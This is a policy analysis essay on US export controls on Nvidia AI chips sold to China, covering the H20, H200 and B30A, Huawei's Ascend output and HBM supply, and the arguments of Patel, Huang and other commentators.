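On 17 November 2026 Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, told analysts that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. In August the company had assumed it would have no revenue from data-centre processors in China. Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping the Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give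 a reason, Reuters reported. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally about national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with the estimated stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At the $25,000 to $30,000 usually given for an H100, it would pay for 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Either most of the 600,000 are not included in that quarter's licensed sales, or the estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

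Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to a weaker product that complies with the export rules. AsiaOne cites an October report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a list price of over $35 billion. That is a little under $12,000 each, about the price of an H20. Given the H20's history, these orders may not all become sales.

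There is no public sign that the government has withdrawn the April 2025 requirement for the H20. The newest rule instead covers Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 19 November 2026, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. About 760 H100s would reach that limit, and data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires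 licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

The US government has changed what it measures several times:

| Control | Calculating speed | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | yes | no | yes |
| October 2023 rule | yes | no | no |
| April 2025 notice to Nvidia | no | yes | yes |
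| January 2026 review policy | yes | yes | no |
| November 2026 limit on remote access | yes | no | no |

The November rule is based only on calculating speed and applies to chips above the published thresholds, which Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under. It therefore seems that a non-Chinese company could rent out any number of H20s to Chinese customers from its own data centre outside China without reaching the new limit.

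## What Patel recommended, and Nvidia's case for selling

People who wanted the H20 banned relied heavily on Patel's technical argument, but Patel gave the ban only lukewarm support. He thought chipmaking machines mattered more. After Washington reopened H20 sales, he argued mainly about which chips Nvidia should be allowed to sell next.

### Patel's statements, April 2025 to March 2026

Patel commented most clearly on the restriction in the month it was imposed, in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. "Credit to them for banning the H20," he said, adding that "perhaps that was necessary". But he thought the government had the order completely wrong and should first have cut off the equipment that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and CXMT, its main memory maker, use to produce chips. He argued that the ban was costing Nvidia revenue while China went on importing advanced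 technology, such as American metrology tools, which inspect chips during production and which the rules barely covered. Restricting equipment first makes sense because a chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a machine can go on making chips for years.

In a June conference talk, *The Geopolitics of AI Infrastructure*, Patel (2025) estimated that the restriction had blocked about a million Nvidia chips. He described many leaks in the export controls but made no recommendation about the H20.

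By September the Trump administration had agreed to license the chip. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) took those sales as given. They wrote that the United States should allow a better chip only when China could ship a rival to the H20E, the H20 variant with more memory, "in significant volumes". They also wanted limits on the number of chips.

They thought the H20 could do harm. They expected DeepSeek to progress materially faster with any large supply of chips, since most of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference. They also argued that selling chips to China helps it get by until its own factories catch up, which applies to the H20 as much as to better chips. So they accepted a decision already made but didn't argue much for it. They were much firmer about memory, arguing that no HBM should go to China and that CXMT should go on the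 Entity List, the US register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

Patel spoke more generally in 2026. In February, he said in Latent Space's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis on the $200B AI CapEx, Chip Wars* that there was "certainly some level of control that needs to be had". He sympathized "to some degree" with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants much tighter limits. But Patel said he could argue any side, including that China would have less reason to invade Taiwan if it depended on American chips.

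A few weeks later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said the outcome depended on how fast AI pays off. If it pays off quickly, American companies can reinvest the revenue and get further ahead. If it takes longer, China could build a complete chip supply chain of its own and outproduce everyone else. He was sure that by 2030 China would make its own deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on its current AI chips, and guessed it would make about 100 a year. He expected it to have working versions of the more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines by then, but not many.

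Patel did not plainly call for a ban on the H20 in any of these statements. The "credit" he gave in April 2025 comes closest, but he qualified it in the same sentence.

### Nvidia's argument and the administration's version

Huang set out Nvidia's case at length in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that controls could not keep China from powerful AI because it already had enough computing power. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, of a kind abundant in China. He said electricity is plentiful there, so Chinese companies can link more older chips together and accept the wasted power. By his count, China also has half the world's AI researchers, who can make up for weaker hardware with better algorithms.

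On this view, the controls mostly give a large market to Huawei. Huang worried more that developers around the world would stop building on American technology. Many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. If their makers tune them for Huawei's chips, he argued, countries that adopt the models will buy Huawei's hardware too. Nvidia also has money at stake. In 2025 Kress described China as a nearly $50 billion market for AI chips.

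Dwarkesh Patel replied that, by some estimates, China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States, so American labs would reach dangerous capabilities first and have time to prepare. He added that the number of AI copies a country can run matters too, since a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang agreed that the United States "should always be first" and should always have more computing power, but said China was already past the threshold for the dangers they were discussing. His concession is awkward for him, because if the size of the American lead in computing power matters, selling chips to China has a downside.

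The Trump administration turned the argument into a rule of thumb that Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (2025) calls a "sliding scale". As Huawei's chips improve, the United States lets Nvidia sell better ones, so that Chinese customers always have an American option. The Biden administration had instead tried to hold China at a fixed level. Rhodium expected the sliding scale to cover chips but not chipmaking equipment. That would suit Nvidia, which competes with Huawei.

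The idea resembles an older test in US export law called foreign availability. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the test is whether a foreign supplier offers something of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Patel and his co-authors' condition about the H20E also covers both quality and quantity. They had in effect accepted a sliding scale, but disagreed with Nvidia about how far China had advanced.

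### Can Huawei fill the gap?

In April 2025 Patel sounded a lot like Huang. He told ChinaTalk that even if only 20 percent of SMIC's output worked, the company could make millions of Ascend chips with the equipment it was still allowed to buy. He was impressed by Huawei's new system, which joined 384 Ascends with optical links. It drew about 550 kilowatts, compared with 140 for Nvidia's best rack, but had two to three times the performance. Patel thought the higher power use was acceptable for China because it builds power plants much faster than the United States does.

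The September estimates are far lower:

| Year | Ascend chips, estimated by Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 |
| 2025 | 805,000 |
| 2026, with Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| 2026, if HBM were no constraint | over 5 million |

The April warning was about processors. Patel and colleagues still thought SMIC could make enough of them for millions of Huawei's Ascend chips, but memory was in short supply. China had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. Samsung alone shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between when the US announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them.

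In April Patel believed more HBM was still reaching China through a loophole. A Taiwanese company packaged it with a cheap processor, using solder weak enough for the buyer to remove the memory. By September he and his co-authors thought publicity had closed this route. That left CXMT, which they expected to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

The figures leave some room for doubt. Of the 805,000 Ascends for 2025, 653,000 were 910Cs, which would use about 5.2 million stacks. The rest of that year's chips and those from 2024 were mostly 910Bs. A 910B has half the dies of a 910C, so at four stacks each, these chips would need about 2.6 million more. That leaves roughly 5 million of the 13 million stacks. Packaging failures and other Chinese chip designers may have used up many of them. Otherwise, Huawei could have made another 600,000 or so 910Cs in 2026. Estimates of Huawei's output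 also varied widely. Rhodium cites an internal US government figure of 200,000 Ascends for 2025, which Patel and colleagues considered far too low.

Huang said in April 2026, without giving a source, that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips and had plenty of HBM2, an older type of HBM. Patel and colleagues' estimates for 2024 and 2025 total only 1.3 million, and no public count seems to settle the matter. The tripling of H200 server prices in mainland China suggests that Huawei has not met demand, at least for the best chips.

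Huawei's chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, cites DeepSeek researchers who put the 910C at 60 percent of an H100's performance. When Dwarkesh Patel made a similar comparison with the H200, Huang answered that Chinese companies use twice as many chips. That works only if Huawei can make twice as many, which depends on its memory supply.

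### Do sales slow China's own chip industry?

Nvidia and the administration say that selling chips to China slows its effort to make its own, because every Nvidia chip sold there is a sale that Huawei loses. Patel and his colleagues disagreed, writing that Beijing wanted its own chips well before the US controls and will keep building factories whatever Nvidia sells. Rhodium Group points out that a sliding scale, which would let Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei's improve, could even speed up this effort. By paying for Huawei's research, Beijing could get both a better Huawei chip and access to a better Nvidia chip.

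Nvidia has a better argument based on software. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, accepts that exports won't change SMIC's plans, but thinks they can delay the work of adapting Chinese models and software to Chinese chips. Developers who have a choice will use Nvidia's chips, because its CUDA software is easier to use than Huawei's. The delay might last only a few years. Huawei is reportedly working on a translation layer that would let programs written for CUDA run on its Ascend chips.

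How much this matters depends on how hard it is to switch chips. Patel and colleagues noted that Anthropic serves Claude 4 on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. When Dwarkesh Patel made the same point to Huang, Huang replied that this takes a lot of work, and that buyers in poorer countries will want whatever runs well out of the box. DeepSeek's experience suggests he is at least partly right. According to Patel and colleagues, using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Many companies can't afford to support several kinds of chip the way Anthropic does.

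### Was weak Chinese demand real?

By late summer 2025 Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases, and people who wanted to sell China a better chip cited the lack of interest in the H20. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese companies still wanted it. They believed Beijing was either making a mistake, which it would reverse once Huawei ran out of HBM, or bluffing to get a stronger chip. When China barred its big technology companies from buying Nvidia chips that September, *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter column, by contrast interpreted the ban as a sign of real confidence in Chinese semiconductors.

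Patel and colleagues seem to have been right about Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's chips. When Beijing began letting in H200s in August 2026, buyers wanted far more than it would approve. Patel and his colleagues were less accurate about how the government would respond. They had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, yet Beijing was still rationing Nvidia's chips almost a year later. Either Huawei had more memory than they thought, or Beijing was willing to accept a shortage to protect its own industry.

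The bluffing theory is harder to judge. Trump did approve the H200, a much stronger chip, three months after their article, but Beijing then kept most H200s out of China, which would be odd if it had been bluffing to get better chips.

### The B30A

The stronger chip under discussion in September 2025 was the B30A, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. CSIS's *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production* reports that Nvidia stopped producing the H20 for China and planned a Blackwell alternative. Patel and colleagues said the B30A could have more than ten times the H20's calculating speed and as much memory. It might offer half the performance of Nvidia's top B300 chip at half the price, so a Chinese lab could match the B300 by buying two. They said the H20 and Huawei's 910C were arguably "in the same league", although Nvidia's software was much better, but that the B30A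 would be well ahead of both.

CFR says the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which puts the B30A at about 4.0 terabytes per second, the same as the H20. Nearly all of the B30A's improvement over the H20 would therefore be in calculating speed, the H20's weak point. The H20 was sold for inference, but the B30A would also be strong for training. At ten times the H20's speed, the B30A would have a total processing performance of about 23,700, above the limit of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review.

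Trump decided against sending Blackwell chips to China but approved the H200. The technology newsletter Stratechery endorses that decision on its *AI Chips* page as a return to longstanding US policy. The approval doesn't meet the condition that Patel and colleagues had set. They thought Huawei's 910C came close to the H20E in quality, but expected Huawei to make fewer 910Cs in 2026 than in 2025. The approval would meet their condition only if Huang was right about the "millions".

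### Does the "American stack" include the models?

When Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers addicted to the "American AI stack", he meant chips and the software that runs on them. Patel and colleagues objected that the stack is "American AI on American chips, not just the chips". With more H20s, Chinese companies could serve their own models to more people, at home and abroad, and take customers from American companies. Patel and colleagues suggested that Chinese labs gave their models away partly because they lacked the computing power to serve them, and others could then run them. With enough chips, the labs could keep their models closed and charge for them.

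Huang described AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and applications at the top, and asked why the chip layer should lose a whole market to help the companies that make models. His question about who bears the losses from the controls is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Nvidia sells an H20 once and a Chinese application running on it may take customers from American AI companies for years.

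Like Nvidia, Patel and colleagues wanted to keep China dependent on American hardware, but they wrote that Washington had to balance this against slowing China's AI development. They saw an advantage in renting chips to Chinese companies, because the United States can cut off a rented chip. ByteDance, for example, had trained its Seed models on an American cloud service. Leicht liked the idea too but doubted that Beijing would run its economy on computers that a foreign government could switch off. Patel and colleagues conceded that China wouldn't let large amounts of its data leave the country, so it would still need chips at home. Since November 2026 Washington has also restricted large-scale renting.

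### Commentators for and against a ban

IFP drew a simpler conclusion from Patel's work. In April 2025 it urged BIS to write to Nvidia to stop the pending H20 orders, not knowing that the government had already done so. It said the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, citing the 2023 SemiAnalysis article, but didn't mention that the lead disappears when a chip serves many users. IFP also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 for China used factory capacity that could have made a better chip for an American buyer.

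For the longer term it proposed limiting memory bandwidth, or controlling any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would need a licence if sold separately. Patel and colleagues' call to keep HBM out of China didn't cover HBM packaged with chips. Every H20 sold to China includes some, although Huawei can't easily move it to its own chips.

Venkat Somala, who had argued for a ban at ChinaTalk a month earlier, stressed timing because chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training, so every H20 sold before a ban would help China for years. He also calculated that if Chinese labs were 30 times as efficient at inference, they could do twice as much of it as American labs with a fifteenth of the hardware. The calculation is unconvincing because the efficiency figure came largely from comparing DeepSeek's R1 with a single OpenAI model, and DeepSeek had published its methods for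 anyone to copy.

Some specialists shared Patel's priorities. In *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*, Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed why HBM and chipmaking tools might matter even more than the H20.

Leicht argued for exports on diplomatic grounds. Earlier US controls had targeted China's ability to develop the most advanced models, and officials had said they didn't want to hold back its economy. China plans to use AI throughout that economy, which takes a lot of inference. A ban on inference chips would therefore look like an attack on Chinese growth, and Beijing might respond with sabotage, tighter limits on raw materials or a faster timeline for its plans for Taiwan. Leicht reasoned that the United States has little to gain by provoking such a response if it is already ahead.

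Patel was not sure the argument was strong enough to justify selling the H20. Each H20 that goes to China could free a Huawei chip for export to another country, where it would compete with the American technology that the administration wants the world to use.
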